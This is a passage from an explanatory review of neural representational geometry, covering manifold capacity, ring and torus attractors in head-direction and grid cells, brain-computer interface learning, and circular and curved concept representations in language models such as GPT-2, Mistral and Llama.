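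GLUE calculates a critical number of neurons, which is roughly how many random combinations of the recorded neurons a linear readout needs to separate the categories. This is more informative than testing separability in the full space, because a few categories in thousands of dimensions are almost always separable. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) compares GLUE to an average-case version of the support vector machine, a classifier that finds the best boundary using every available dimension. The paper uses GLUE to look for signs in a network's responses to familiar kinds of data that the network will fail on unfamiliar kinds.

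Suarez Omedas and Williamson (2026), in *Noise-invariant representations of sound emerge along the canonical cortical hierarchy*, applied the older measures of capacity, radius and dimension to hearing. They played pure tones to mice with and without background noise and imaged three types of neuron in auditory cortex. They treated all the responses to each frequency as one manifold, giving eight manifolds, and analysed random sets of 40 neurons. Noise lowered capacity and increased radius and dimension in layer 2/3, which mainly processes signals locally, and in the layer 5 neurons that project to the thalamus and other subcortical targets. None of the three measures changed significantly in the layer 5 neurons that project within the forebrain.

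The subcortical-projecting cells show why population geometry can add to single-cell measurements. Their average tuning curves did not change significantly in noise, yet their manifolds became larger and higher-dimensional, and classifiers trained on their activity became worse at detecting and identifying tones. The absolute capacities are less reliable than these comparisons because the theory assumes many manifolds, and there were only eight frequencies here. Cohen and colleagues found that measured capacity levelled off at about 50 objects. Suarez Omedas and Williamson did not measure the mice's hearing or perturb the cells, and they note that linking the geometry to perception would require a behavioural test, ideally combined with perturbation.

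### Learning a category from a few examples

Capacity concerns whether a suitable boundary exists, but an animal or a network also has to find one. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, analysed a simple method for finding it. The learner averages its activity over *m* examples of each category to form two prototypes, then assigns each new item to the nearer one, so the boundary lies halfway between the prototypes.

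The predicted error on new members of category *a*, when the alternative is *b*, is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds a signal-to-noise ratio. Its main terms are

SNR = ½ × [*S* + (*R*_b²/*R*_a² − 1)/*m*] / √(1/(*D*_a*m*) + *O*_b/*m* + *O*_a)

Four features of the geometry enter this formula:

- *S* is the signal, the squared distance between the two centres divided by the squared radius of *a*. A larger signal reduces errors.
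- The term with the two radii is a bias against the larger category. With few examples, its prototype is a poor guide to its centre, so its members are often closer to the prototype of the more compact category.
- *D*_a is the dimension of *a*, measured by the participation ratio.
- *O*_a and *O*_b measure how much each category varies along the line between the centres. The *O*_a term remains however many examples the learner has, because prototypes contain no information about spread.

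Higher dimension reduces errors here, although it lowers capacity. Suppose the two categories are equally large, *S* is 1, there is no overlap and the learner has one example of each. The predicted error is 16 per cent at dimension 4 and 0.6 per cent at dimension 25. In high dimensions, the distances from a new item to the examples vary less by chance. This benefit fades with more examples because averaging them also removes the noise. Capacity depends on the farthest point of each manifold, since every point must be on the correct side, whereas an error rate mostly reflects typical points.

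Sorscher and colleagues tested the formula on a ResNet-50 trained on 1,000 kinds of object. The prototype rule then distinguished between pairs drawn from 1,000 new kinds with 98.6 per cent accuracy when given five examples of each kind, and 92.0 per cent when given one. The formula predicted which pairs would be difficult, including those where one kind was harder to recognise than the other. For example, given one example each of two flowers, prairie gentian and plumbago, the rule recognised 87 per cent of the prairie gentians but only 44 per cent of the plumbagos, which is worse than guessing. *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) found that the same theory accurately predicted errors on abstract visual rules that its networks had not seen in training.

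The formula also worked for recordings from macaques. A computer given five examples learned the categories with 84 per cent accuracy from the activity of 168 neurons in inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of object vision, compared with 69 per cent from activity in the earlier area V4. This shows that a downstream neuron could learn the categories this way, but the tests did not examine whether any neuron does.

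Similar accuracy can come from different geometry. In the networks, dimension rose sharply in early and middle layers and then fell, whereas in the macaque data it was lowest in V4 and rose again in inferotemporal cortex. Using brain scans, St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024) found in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* that accuracy varied across human visual cortex mainly with the distance between manifold centres, but across most network layers it varied with dimension.

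### Generalising to new conditions

A linear readout sometimes has to apply what it learned in one situation to another. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* gives the example of red and blue circles and triangles. A decoder learns to tell circles from triangles using only the red shapes and is then tested on the blue ones. Its accuracy on the blue shapes is the cross-condition generalisation performance for shape. Ordinary cross-validation would train the decoder on all four stimuli and test it on new trials of the same four.

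*The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) defines a variable as abstract if a linear decoder for it transfers to new conditions better than it would if the conditions had random positions in activation space. The paper compares this transfer with shattering dimensionality, the average accuracy of linear decoders over every way of splitting the conditions into two equal groups.

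The two measures, transfer and separability, can conflict. Suppose the red circle is at (0, 0), the red triangle at (1, 0), the blue circle at (0, 1) and the blue triangle at (1, 1). A shape decoder trained on the red pair puts its boundary halfway between them, and that boundary also separates the blue pair correctly. A colour decoder trained on the circles likewise works on the triangles. However, no line can separate the red circle and blue triangle from the other two points, because the two pairs lie on crossing diagonals of a square. If the four points are instead placed at random in a space with many dimensions, a linear decoder can separate any pair from the other two, but transfer is at chance.

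Bending the square slightly gives a compromise. If the blue triangle moves by half a side along a third axis, the diagonals no longer meet and a linear readout can separate every split. A shape decoder trained on the blue pair now has a tilted boundary but still classifies the red pair correctly, and it would fail only if the triangle moved by a full side or more. The new split is more sensitive to noise, because its gap is only 0.24 of a side, compared with a full side for shape or colour.

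Rings have the same trade-off. *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation* describes a hypothetical decoder that is trained to tell top from bottom on the left half of a ring and then tested on the right half. The decoder transfers well if the ring is flat and less well if the ring bends into more dimensions. Narrow tuning curves should therefore let a linear readout separate more combinations of directions, but make a rule learned on one part of the ring less likely to work on the rest.

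Bernardi and colleagues looked for such a compromise in monkeys that had learned two sets of rules for the same four images. The rules switched without warning every 50 to 70 trials. After seeing one or more images under the new rules, the monkeys responded better than chance to images they had not yet seen since the switch, so they were inferring which rules applied. In hippocampus and two prefrontal areas, several variables, including the hidden context, were abstract by the transfer test, while shattering dimensionality remained high. The geometry also changed with the monkeys' performance, which suggests a connection with behaviour, but recordings alone can't show that the monkeys used the geometry to make the inference.

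A decoder's ability to transfer between sets of stimuli can develop with learning. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, prefrontal neurons that distinguished two contexts with one set of stimuli did not initially do so with another. The correlation between the neurons' context selectivity in the two sets was −0.15, not significantly above zero. After training, the correlation was 0.37, and a context decoder trained on either set worked on the other.

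A score far below chance can also reveal shared structure. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* describes people chasing prey in an on-screen game. A decoder trained to tell left from right for the player's own position was 73 per cent accurate for the prey they were chasing, but only 32 per cent accurate for the other prey. Guessing would give about 50 per cent, so the hippocampus represented the other prey's position along a similar axis with left and right reversed. An experimenter can flip the decoder's answers to recover the position, but a downstream neuron with fixed weights would get it wrong about two times in three.

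## Recordings and perturbations in brains

The clearest ring recorded in a mammal comes from the anterodorsal nucleus of the thalamus, a small area deep in the brain with many head-direction cells. Researchers recorded there from seven mice foraging in an open enclosure. Three of the mice provided 37, 22 and 10 cells. The researchers counted each cell's spikes in steps of about a tenth of a second, and the counts from each step gave one point in activation space. They kept every thalamic cell, whether or not it seemed tuned to direction.

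Using persistent homology, the researchers found one long-lived loop and no sign of a torus. They then fitted a closed curve through the points, marked off equal lengths along it, and assigned each moment's activity to the nearest mark. They did all this without the animal's head angle, yet the marks followed the measured angle closely once they matched the starting point and direction of travel. Equal turns of the head therefore moved the activity by equal distances along the ring. A circuit that tracks direction by adding up turns needs this property, because a turn of 10 degrees has to have the same effect from any starting direction.

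In one session, position on the ring accounted for about 94 per cent of the covariance between neurons, compared with about 75 per cent for measured head direction. Part of the gap could be measurement error, but an animal can also be wrong about which way it is facing, and the ring would then show the direction its brain represents. These recordings are good evidence that the points form a shape and that position on it tracks a variable, but they don't show that other brain areas use that position.

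### The grid-cell torus

Grid cells, in the entorhinal cortex, fire at many places in an enclosure, and these places form a lattice of equilateral triangles. The cells are grouped into modules, and within a module the lattices have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another. When a rat moves one lattice spacing along either of two lattice directions, every cell in the module returns to its earlier firing rate, so the population returns to the same point in activation space. The positions within one four-sided tile of the lattice therefore produce all the module's states. Opposite edges of the tile produce the same states, and joining them makes a torus.

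Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, looked for this torus in three rats. They used Neuropixels probes, thin silicon shanks with hundreds of recording sites, to record 7,671 neurons over four sessions, and identified six modules of 66 to 189 grid cells. They reduced each module's activity to six principal components and applied persistent homology. All six modules had the loops and void expected of a torus, and these features lasted longer than any in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data. The shuffles shifted each cell's spikes in time to break the coordination between cells. The comparison therefore rules out a torus produced by unrelated cells, but the torus could still come from an input the cells share.

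The rats also ran on a raised track shaped like a wagon wheel, where the lattices of single cells became distorted but the torus did not. The place on the torus where a cell fired most moved by an average of 32 degrees between the open enclosure and the track, compared with 136 degrees when Gardner and colleagues matched cells at random. In five of the six modules, position on the torus predicted the cells' firing better than the rat's position in the room did, in both environments.

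Using recordings and a simple model, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) found that neural oscillations play a key role in making the torus appear in grid cell activity (*The role of oscillations in grid cells’ toroidal topology*). A torus in a recording therefore does not directly show how the cells are connected.

### Why sleep is a test

As the three-cell example showed, a directional signal alone can produce a ring. During sleep the head stays still and the eyes are closed, so the cells' coordination should weaken or change if the ring depends on sensory input. But if connections within the brain restrict the cells to certain joint patterns, those patterns should continue.

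In the mouse thalamus, activity during rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep lay on essentially the same ring as during waking, although position on the ring no longer corresponded to anything in the world. In deeper, non-REM sleep, the ring became a cone. The angle around the cone still represented direction, and the distance from its tip followed the overall firing rate, which rises and falls slowly in this stage. The amount of activity was therefore less constrained in non-REM sleep, but the cells kept their circular order.

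Gardner and colleagues found the torus in five of six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. In one of the modules that lacked a torus in slow-wave sleep, they found it when they analysed only the 69 cells that fire in bursts. The module that lacked a torus in both stages had only 72 cells, which may have been too few to detect it.

The argument is stronger for grid cells than for head direction, because grid-cell activity forms a torus, a shape that can't come from a flat floor. A feedforward network, in which grid cells combine signals from elsewhere without influencing one another, can still produce a torus. But place cells in the hippocampus, a likely source of such signals, change how they fire together between environments and between waking and sleep, while the torus stays the same. Gardner and colleagues conclude that only models with connections among the grid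 cells predict a torus that persists through these changes, though they don't rule out that feedforward signals also contribute.

Sleep removes input from the outside world but not from the rest of the brain, so the recordings can't show whether the thalamic ring arises in the thalamus, in another area that drives it, or in a loop between them.

### How a ring attractor holds and moves a bump

The leading explanation for the ring is a ring attractor, a circuit that can hold any of a continuous range of stable activity patterns. The model places head-direction cells on a circle by preferred direction, regardless of where they are in the tissue. Each cell excites those with similar preferences and, through inhibitory neurons, suppresses the whole population. If the cells around 90° become active, they keep one another firing while the inhibition silences the rest. This patch of activity, called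 a bump, lasts after the input that started it ends.

Chen, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation*, describe such circuits with the equation

τ ∂*u*(*x*, *t*)/∂*t* = −*u*(*x*, *t*) + ∫ ω(*x*, *x*′) *F*(*u*(*x*′, *t*)) d*x*′

Here *u*(*x*, *t*) is the activity at time *t* of cells that prefer direction *x*. The first term on the right makes activity decay at a speed set by τ. The integral adds the input from all the other cells, where ω is the strength of each connection and *F* converts activity into a firing rate. A bump is steady when the two terms cancel. If the strength of a connection depends only on the difference between the cells' preferred directions, the terms still cancel when the bump slides to another position. Each direction therefore has its own steady bump, and together these states form a ring in activation space.

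Models move the bump with two groups of rotation cells, both of which receive input from the head-direction cells. One group sends its output back slightly clockwise of where its input came from, and the other slightly anticlockwise. When the animal turns clockwise, the clockwise group becomes more active and excites the leading edge of the bump, while the general inhibition suppresses the trailing edge. The bump slides until the turn ends. Cells that respond to landmarks can correct any error that builds up.

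Perturbing the activity is a stronger test than recording it during sleep. An experimenter could move the state along the ring, to the pattern for another direction, or off the ring, to a pattern that doesn't normally occur for any direction.

| Test | Ring attractor | Ring set by a directional input |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the input | Activity remains on the ring | The ring disappears |
| Push along the ring | Activity stays at the new position | Activity returns to the old position |
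| Push off the ring | Activity returns to the ring | Activity returns to the old position |

In the equation, a small push along the ring neither grows nor shrinks, whereas a small push in any other direction decays exponentially. At a decay rate of 20 per second, for example, only 14 per cent of the push would remain after a tenth of a second. If activity returns to the ring after being pushed off it, that is weak evidence by itself, because both explanations predict it. A push along the ring distinguishes between the explanations if no landmark is in view to pull the bump back.

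Natural fluctuations in the sleeping mice were consistent with an attractor. When activity was off the ring, it tended to move back towards it, and on the ring it moved equally in both directions. In REM sleep it wandered along the ring like a random walk, typically covering about 60 degrees in a second in one mouse. Diffusion was 20 to 50 times what a matched attractor model predicted from independent noise in each neuron. Such noise moves activity along the ring only weakly, because with *N* neurons only about 1/*N* of its variance points in that direction. The faster diffusion therefore suggests a shared input that pushes activity along the ring, as the signal from rotation cells would.

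### Shared subspaces in motor cortex

Most work on movement uses "manifold" in the looser sense of a flat subspace. Gallego, Perich and colleagues recorded from the hand area of primary motor cortex in three macaques (*Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors*, 2018). Their 96-electrode arrays detected 66 units on average. The monkeys moved a cursor with their wrists, squeezed a tube, or picked up a ball and dropped it. For each task, 12 principal components accounted for about 73 per cent of the variance.

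Single units behaved differently from task to task, with average correlations of only 0.15 across the wrist tasks and 0.11 between the two grasping tasks. The subspaces were much more alike. Two 12-dimensional subspaces have 12 angles between them, all zero if the subspaces coincide. The three smallest averaged 8, 11 and 15 degrees, below the thresholds of 31, 39 and 45 degrees obtained from surrogate data that preserved the covariances over time and across targets, but not across neurons. A subspace fitted to one task also captured 83 per cent as much of another task's variance as that task's own subspace did.

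Gallego and colleagues propose that motor cortex produces varied movements by combining a stable set of population patterns. The similarity in activity across tasks could also come partly from the tasks themselves, which all used the hand or wrist and had a similar sequence of waiting, moving and holding. *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* reports that activity followed similar paths in different mice performing the same reach and pull, even in the striatum, which has no direct connection to the spinal cord. Different brains don't have identical wiring, so shared behaviour as well as shared anatomy may shape the activity.

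Activity can also occupy different subspaces within one task. Dotov, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifolds in the Medial Premotor Cortex During Switching From Attending to Tapping*, studied two macaques that watched a flashing metronome and then tapped in time with it. When tapping began, activity moved into a different subspace, where it followed a loop on each beat. They applied PCA to 402 cells from one monkey and 1,744 from the other, pooled over many days. Because timing varies between sessions, this pooling makes the loops weaker evidence of rotation.

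### Many dimensions in larger recordings

Larger recordings in sensory cortex, by contrast, have found variance spread across many dimensions. In 2019 Stringer and colleagues imaged about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice while the mice viewed 2,800 natural images. They showed each image twice and counted only variance that appeared both times, to exclude noise. The variance of the *n*th principal component fell roughly as 1/*n*, with no point at which the remaining components became negligible. If this rule held exactly for 2,800 components, the first ten would hold 34 per cent of the variance and the first hundred 61 per cent.

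A decline of this kind, in proportion to 1/*n*^α, is a power law. Stringer and colleagues proved that α has to exceed 1 + 2/*d* if the code is smooth, where *d* is the number of dimensions of the stimulus set. In a smooth code, a small enough change in the image produces only a small change in the response. A ring shows where the bound comes from:

1. Its principal components are sines and cosines with *p* cycles per turn. A component with more cycles changes faster, and contributes *p*² times its variance to the population's squared rate of change.
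2. If the variance falls as 1/*p*^α, the total squared rate of change is a sum of terms proportional to *p*^(2−α). This sum is finite only if α is greater than 3, which is 1 + 2/*d* for *d* = 1.
3. With *d* variables, the number of components with up to *p* cycles grows as *p*^*d*, so the *n*th component has about *n*^(1/*d*) cycles. The same sum is then finite only if α is greater than 1 + 2/*d*.

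Natural images vary in many ways, so the lower bound on the exponent is close to 1, and the measured exponent was about 1.04. With simpler images of eight and four dimensions, the exponents were about 1.5 and 1.65, above bounds of 1.25 and 1.5. With gratings that varied only in direction, the exponent was about 3.5 and the bound 3. The visual cortex thus spread its responses over almost as many dimensions as a smooth code allows. The pattern remained after Stringer and colleagues removed the natural images' own power law, so it did not simply come from the statistics of the images.

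Manley and colleagues (2024) imaged up to a million neurons across the mouse cortex while the animals behaved spontaneously. They counted a dimension as reliable if separate halves of the population shared it. The number of reliable dimensions grew with the number of neurons and showed no sign of levelling off, but sixteen dimensions correlated with behaviour held half of the variance. The other reliable dimensions had no obvious link to what the animal was doing or sensing, so their function is unknown. It would be premature to call them noise, because independent noise in single neurons would not be shared between the two halves.

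The low dimensionality found in motor cortex therefore partly reflects the scale of the recordings. A recording of 66 units can't reveal more than 66 dimensions, and a subspace that captures 73 per cent of the variance leaves out more than a quarter of it. The activity left out can also carry a signal. In mouse visual cortex, *Sleep reveals dynamics integrating and segregating movement and stimulus representations in V1* reports that visual stimuli evoked more activity outside the main manifold than movements did.

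Simple tasks lower the dimension too, as *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* notes. Suppose a monkey reaches to eight targets and a researcher averages the activity over each reach. The eight averages span at most seven dimensions after the researcher subtracts their mean, however many neurons are recorded. Tracking the activity over time adds dimensions, but only a few if the activity changes slowly and the reach is short.

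This explanation fails for the navigation circuits. The foraging mice varied their location, direction, speed and rate of turning, so their behaviour had at least five dimensions, but the thalamic ring had only one. Activity can also have more dimensions than behaviour. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* found the two-dimensional torus in mice that could only run forwards on a wheel with their heads fixed. Low dimension in these circuits is more likely to come from the circuits themselves, whereas a low-dimensional result in cortex needs to be checked with a richer task and more neurons.

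### Learning inside and outside the subspace

Experimenters can use a brain-computer interface to test whether a subspace limits neural activity or merely describes it. A monkey moves a cursor by changing the activity of recorded neurons, without moving its arm. As *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties* explains, the experimenter chooses the decoder that converts activity into cursor movement and so knows exactly which patterns will succeed.

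In 2014 Sadtler and colleagues recorded about 90 units in the motor cortex of macaques and found a ten-dimensional subspace that held the units' shared variation. Their decoder first reduced the activity to a position in this subspace, then converted that position into a cursor velocity. Once a monkey could control the cursor, the researchers changed the decoder in one of two ways. An inside change altered how positions in the subspace moved the cursor, so patterns the monkey already produced could still work. An outside change altered how the units contributed to the decoder's ten dimensions, so good control required new combinations of activity.

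Suppose the activity of two neurons always rises and falls together, so it lies along a diagonal line. Reversing the cursor's response to their sum is an inside change, and the monkey only has to raise activity where it used to lower it. If the cursor instead follows the difference between them, which is an outside change, it won't move until the neurons stop firing together.

The monkeys regained much of their control within hours after changes inside the subspace but made little progress after changes outside it. Almani, Lazzari and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied sensorimotor control*, cite this difference as evidence that manifolds affect the speed of learning. The difference also strengthens the claim that the points form a shape, because the activity stayed near the subspace even when leaving it would have earned more reward. It doesn't show that later stages of the brain read positions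 in the subspace, because in this experiment the experimenter's computer read them.

Longer training can overcome this limit. In 2019 Oby and colleagues trained monkeys over several days to use a decoder that required activity outside the subspace, introducing it in steps. The animals learned to control the cursor, and new activity patterns appeared. The subspace is best understood as the range of patterns that existing connections make easy to produce. Training can extend this range, probably by changing some of those connections.

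A subspace describes which states are possible but not the order in which activity visits them. In 2025, Oby and colleagues tested whether monkeys could reverse that order. When a monkey moved the cursor from target A to target B, its neural activity followed a different path than when it moved the cursor from B to A. The experimenters showed the monkeys a view of their own activity in which the two paths looked different, then rewarded them for following one of the natural paths backwards. The monkeys couldn't do it even though they had already produced every state on the path, so the obstacle was the order of the states.

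This result is expected of a recurrent network, because its present state largely determines its next one. It supports the idea that the network generates the time courses, and it casts doubt on accounts in which a monkey can choose any sequence of permitted states. The experiment did not test whether motor cortex produces arm movements through those time courses. Given the 2019 result, much longer training might also weaken this limit.

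### Moving the bump in flies

In the fruit fly's heading circuit, neurons called E-PG cells form a ring that is visible under a microscope. The ring lies in a structure called the ellipsoid body, and a single bump of activity moves around it as the fly turns. In 2017 Kim and colleagues used light to activate E-PG cells at chosen points on the ring in head-fixed, flying flies. A new bump formed under the light, and the old one disappeared. After the light went off, the new bump persisted and moved naturally.

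This experiment pushed the activity along the ring, and the activity stayed where the experimenters had put it. The old bump disappeared, which fits the model, where general inhibition allows only one bump at a time. The results support the claim that the points form a ring and show that the circuit maintains it, but they don't by themselves show that the fly uses the bump.

Green and colleagues supplied that evidence in 2019. Tethered flies can walk long distances in a constant direction relative to a visual cue. When the experimenters briefly rotated the bump, the flies slowed and turned in the direction that would return it to its earlier position. Later stages therefore read the bump's position, which is the third claim.

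The fly also provides the best evidence in any animal that a computation uses the shape of neural activity itself. Electron microscopy has mapped the connections of individual neurons in this part of the fly's brain. *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition* (Langdon, Genkin and Engel, 2023) describes how these connections match the ring attractor. P-EN neurons receive input from E-PG cells and project back to neighbouring positions, clockwise from one side of the brain and anticlockwise from the other. These are the rotation cells theorists had proposed more than 20 years earlier. The circuit updates the heading by moving activity around a circle, so a code that merely gave each heading a distinct pattern would not work with this wiring.

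### Pushes along and off a line

Mammals have no such visible layout, so experimenters first have to work out which cells to stimulate. In 2024 Vinograd and colleagues did this in male mice, in a part of the hypothalamus involved in aggression. Earlier modelling had suggested that activity there follows a line attractor, in which stable states form a line instead of a ring. Position along the line appeared to represent the intensity of an aggressive state.

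The mice, with their heads fixed under a microscope, watched other mice fight. The researchers identified cells that contributed to the line and stimulated small groups of them with patterned light. Each pulse moved the activity farther along the line, and the activity persisted between pulses. When the researchers pushed the activity off the line, it quickly returned. Cells that contributed to the line had stronger functional connections with one another, and the line was more stable in mice with stronger connections.

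Both kinds of perturbation produced the results that an attractor predicts, in living mammalian tissue. These results support the claim that neural activity has a shape that the brain maintains. The evidence linking position along the line to aggressive state comes from the recordings. Because the mice couldn't attack, the experiment did not show whether moving activity along the line makes an animal more aggressive, so it doesn't establish that later stages of processing use the position.

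The same approach can provide evidence against a continuous attractor. Almani and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers stimulated a frontal motor area while mice prepared to lick left or right. Activity built up steadily during the preparation, as it would if it were moving along a line. After the stimulation, it either returned quickly to its earlier path or switched to the path for the other choice, rather than staying at an intermediate position. This suggests two separate stable states, with an outside signal producing the steady build-up. Recordings alone could not have distinguished this explanation from a continuous attractor.

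### Mechanisms or summaries of connectivity

Neuroscientists disagree about what these shapes are. In *A neural manifold view of the brain* (2025), Perich and Narain argue that manifolds describe a "meaningful biological entity", the collective states available to a population. Connections within the circuit and outside factors such as behaviour limit those states. Langdon and colleagues think a manifold summarises the activity of many varied neurons but doesn't explain it, and that researchers can't use it to make testable predictions without linking it to connections.

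Different circuits can produce the same manifold. A ring can come from excitation between neighbouring head-direction cells, as in the fly. It can also come from patterned inhibition between head-direction and rotation cells, which would fit rodents better because their head-direction cells seem to lack strong connections with one another. Similarly, in the simulations of *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor*, attractors with different geometries produced grid maps with similar spacing and regularity.

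The brain-computer interface experiments are good evidence against the stronger part of the criticism. Sadtler and colleagues used the subspace alone, without knowing any of the connections between neurons, to predict which decoders monkeys would learn quickly. Because it predicted the outcome of a new experiment, the subspace is more than a convenient way to plot data. But it didn't explain why some patterns were hard to produce or show which connections would have to change.

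Some networks leave little difference between the two views. Suppose that the strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i* is *m*ᵢ*n*ⱼ, where **m** and **n** are fixed lists of numbers, one for each neuron. The input that each neuron receives from the rest of the network is then

*m*ᵢ × (*n*₁*r*₁ + *n*₂*r*₂ + …)

where *r*ⱼ is the firing rate of neuron *j*. The sum in brackets is the same for every neuron. The network in effect reduces its activity to one number and sends it back along the direction **m**, so the activity that it sustains by itself stays close to a line. Adding a few more pairs of lists gives a subspace with a few more dimensions. Langdon and colleagues describe evidence that circuits whose neurons respond to mixtures of variables may work in this way. In such a network, the directions of the manifold are also features of the connections.

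To determine whether a real cortical circuit has this structure, Langdon and colleagues call for measurements of activity and connections in the same neurons, or for perturbations that test a specific model. Fehrman and Meliza propose another kind of perturbation. In a simulated network of spiking neurons, they continually adjusted the images shown to the network so that its activity followed a chosen path on the manifold. Researchers could use such control in an animal to test whether different paths lead to different behaviour. Neither the wiring nor the exact mechanism of the rodent head-direction ring is yet known.

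## Circles, curves and surfaces observed in language models

Unlike neuroscientists, who see only a sample of cells, researchers who study language models can record every unit at every layer, for any text. But they have to choose the prompts, the layer, the token at which to read the residual stream, and the projection used to plot thousands of dimensions. The shapes they find depend on these choices, sometimes heavily.

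### Weekdays and months

Engels and colleagues found calendar circles in two ways. In the first, they searched ordinary text without choosing a concept in advance. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and grouped similar directions. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, one group responded to weekdays, another to months and a third to years of the twentieth century. When they applied PCA to each group's part of the activations, the days and the months each formed a circle in calendar order.

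These circles appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured how strongly the group was active, so the full shape is closer to a cone, with the day as the angle and the strength as the distance from the tip. The same search in layer 8 of Mistral 7B, a larger open model, found both circles again, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January. These positions match the calendar, which is good evidence that the angle tracks time.

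The second method used prompts about calendar arithmetic, such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". Combining seven days with seven durations gave 49 prompts, and combining twelve months with twelve durations gave 144. Engels and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the token for the day or month and applied PCA across the prompts. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the activations formed a circle in the first two components at many layers, including layer 30 for Mistral's weekdays and layer 5 for Llama's months.

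Twelve months can be arranged around a loop in nearly 20 million orders, so calendar order is very unlikely to arise by chance, even if a researcher inspected many planes. But a closed random walk would give the same picture, as it would for seven weekday averages.

GPT-2 has circles for both weekdays and months, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions and 10 of the 144 month questions correctly, about as many as by guessing. Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125 correctly. A circle therefore reveals little about whether a model uses it. These observations support the first two of the four claims but not the two about use, which Engels and colleagues tested with interventions. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating a subspace as showing where a model encodes a concept and the shape inside it as only a candidate for what the model computes with.

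### When two dimensions count as one feature

A plot of two components always has two dimensions, so a circle in it could be two separate features that the plot combines. To exclude this, Engels and colleagues define a feature as irreducible only if it can't be separated into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude, for example, would be reducible if they were independent of each other. A set of directions for dog breeds would also be reducible if a mention of a poodle activated only the poodle direction, and likewise for every other breed.

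If the days of the week are seven equally common points on a perfect circle, their two coordinates aren't independent, because the sine of each day's angle determines its cosine. The coordinates share at least 1.95 bits of information however the axes are rotated, whereas independent coordinates would share none.

Engels and colleagues test for parts that never occur together by measuring the largest fraction of points that fit into a thin straight band. This fraction is large when the parts never occur together, because every point where one part is inactive lies on a line. On the perfect circle, a thin band holds at most two of the seven days, or 29 per cent of the points.

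The weekday group in GPT-2 scored between two artificial features that Engels and colleagues built for comparison, one irreducible and one reducible, which suggests that irreducibility in real models is a matter of degree. The weekday coordinates shared 0.95 bits of information, and the best band held 47.5 per cent of the points. The irreducible feature scored 2.68 bits and 18 per cent, and the reducible one 0.37 bits and 64 per cent. Words that activate the weekday group only weakly lie near the centre of the circle, which probably explains part of its difference from the irreducible feature. In a ranking that combined both measures, weekdays came 9th of 1,000 groups, years 15th and months 28th.

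The definition is also purely statistical, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge, so it doesn't determine what a circle is made of. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) rebuilds the shapes of dates and colours from the strengths of a few single-direction features. The three head-direction cells likewise formed a ring, although each cell was a single axis. A circle alone therefore doesn't refute the view that a model's basic features are single directions.

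### Places, years and ages

Earlier researchers looked for straight directions. In 2023 Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes to read the latitude and longitude of places, and the dates of people and events, from a model's activations. Plotting the predicted latitude and longitude of each place gives a map. The activations clearly contain this information, and researchers took such results as support for the linear representation hypothesis. However, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* that this analysis considered only a flat projection.

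A linear probe can predict latitude and longitude well even if the model's map of places is curved. If places were spread evenly over a perfect sphere in activation space, a linear probe would account for 99 per cent of the variance in latitude and 56 per cent in longitude. It would account for more of the variance in longitude within a single country, where the surface is nearly flat.

Engels and colleagues describe GPT-2's representation of twentieth-century years as circular, while Tiblias and colleagues describe it as U-shaped. An open curve makes more sense, because 1900 and 1999 aren't adjacent. But the U could also be the horseshoe that PCA produces from ordered data, in which case it shows only that the model represents nearby years similarly.

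In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for more such curves in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote template sentences that varied only one concept, such as a person's age or the temperature, and applied PCA to the activations. Ages and temperatures formed curves, and weekdays formed a loop. Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface (a paraboloid), where hue varied around the bowl and lightness was the other coordinate. In each case, nearby points had similar meanings.

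Templates produce clean pictures because they keep the rest of the sentence fixed. The chosen concept then causes most of the variance, so the leading components must reflect it. The pictures show how the model arranges ages relative to one another, but not how prominent age is in the model's activity on ordinary text. Bhalla and colleagues are cautious about the word "manifold", which they call partly convention and "partly hope".

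### Beliefs, emotions and grids

Some concepts need two coordinates. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) examines how models represent their predictions about numbers. The activations lie on a curved sheet whose coordinates are the mean and spread of the predicted numbers. The model doesn't encode the two separately, since adding a curve for the mean to a curve for the spread doesn't reproduce the sheet. The experiments cover only numerical prompts, partly because most concepts in ordinary language have no obvious scale along which to vary them.

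Psychologists often place emotions on two axes, valence (how positive the emotion is) and arousal (how energetic it is). Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds* compares this arrangement with one from Llama 3.1 8B. The model read short stories and, after each sentence, rated the story so far from 0 to 10 for happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust and surprise. The researchers used the ratings to find a centroid for each emotion and plotted the centroids with UMAP, a nonlinear method that mainly preserves which points are neighbours. The layout resembled one from human judgments, but this is evidence for a rough similarity at most, because there are only six points and UMAP can distort the distances between them.

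They also recorded activations at the last token of each sentence without asking the model anything. As a story's mood changed, these activations moved along a surface that the researchers had fitted to them. Mood changes within a single text, much as head direction changes within a recording.

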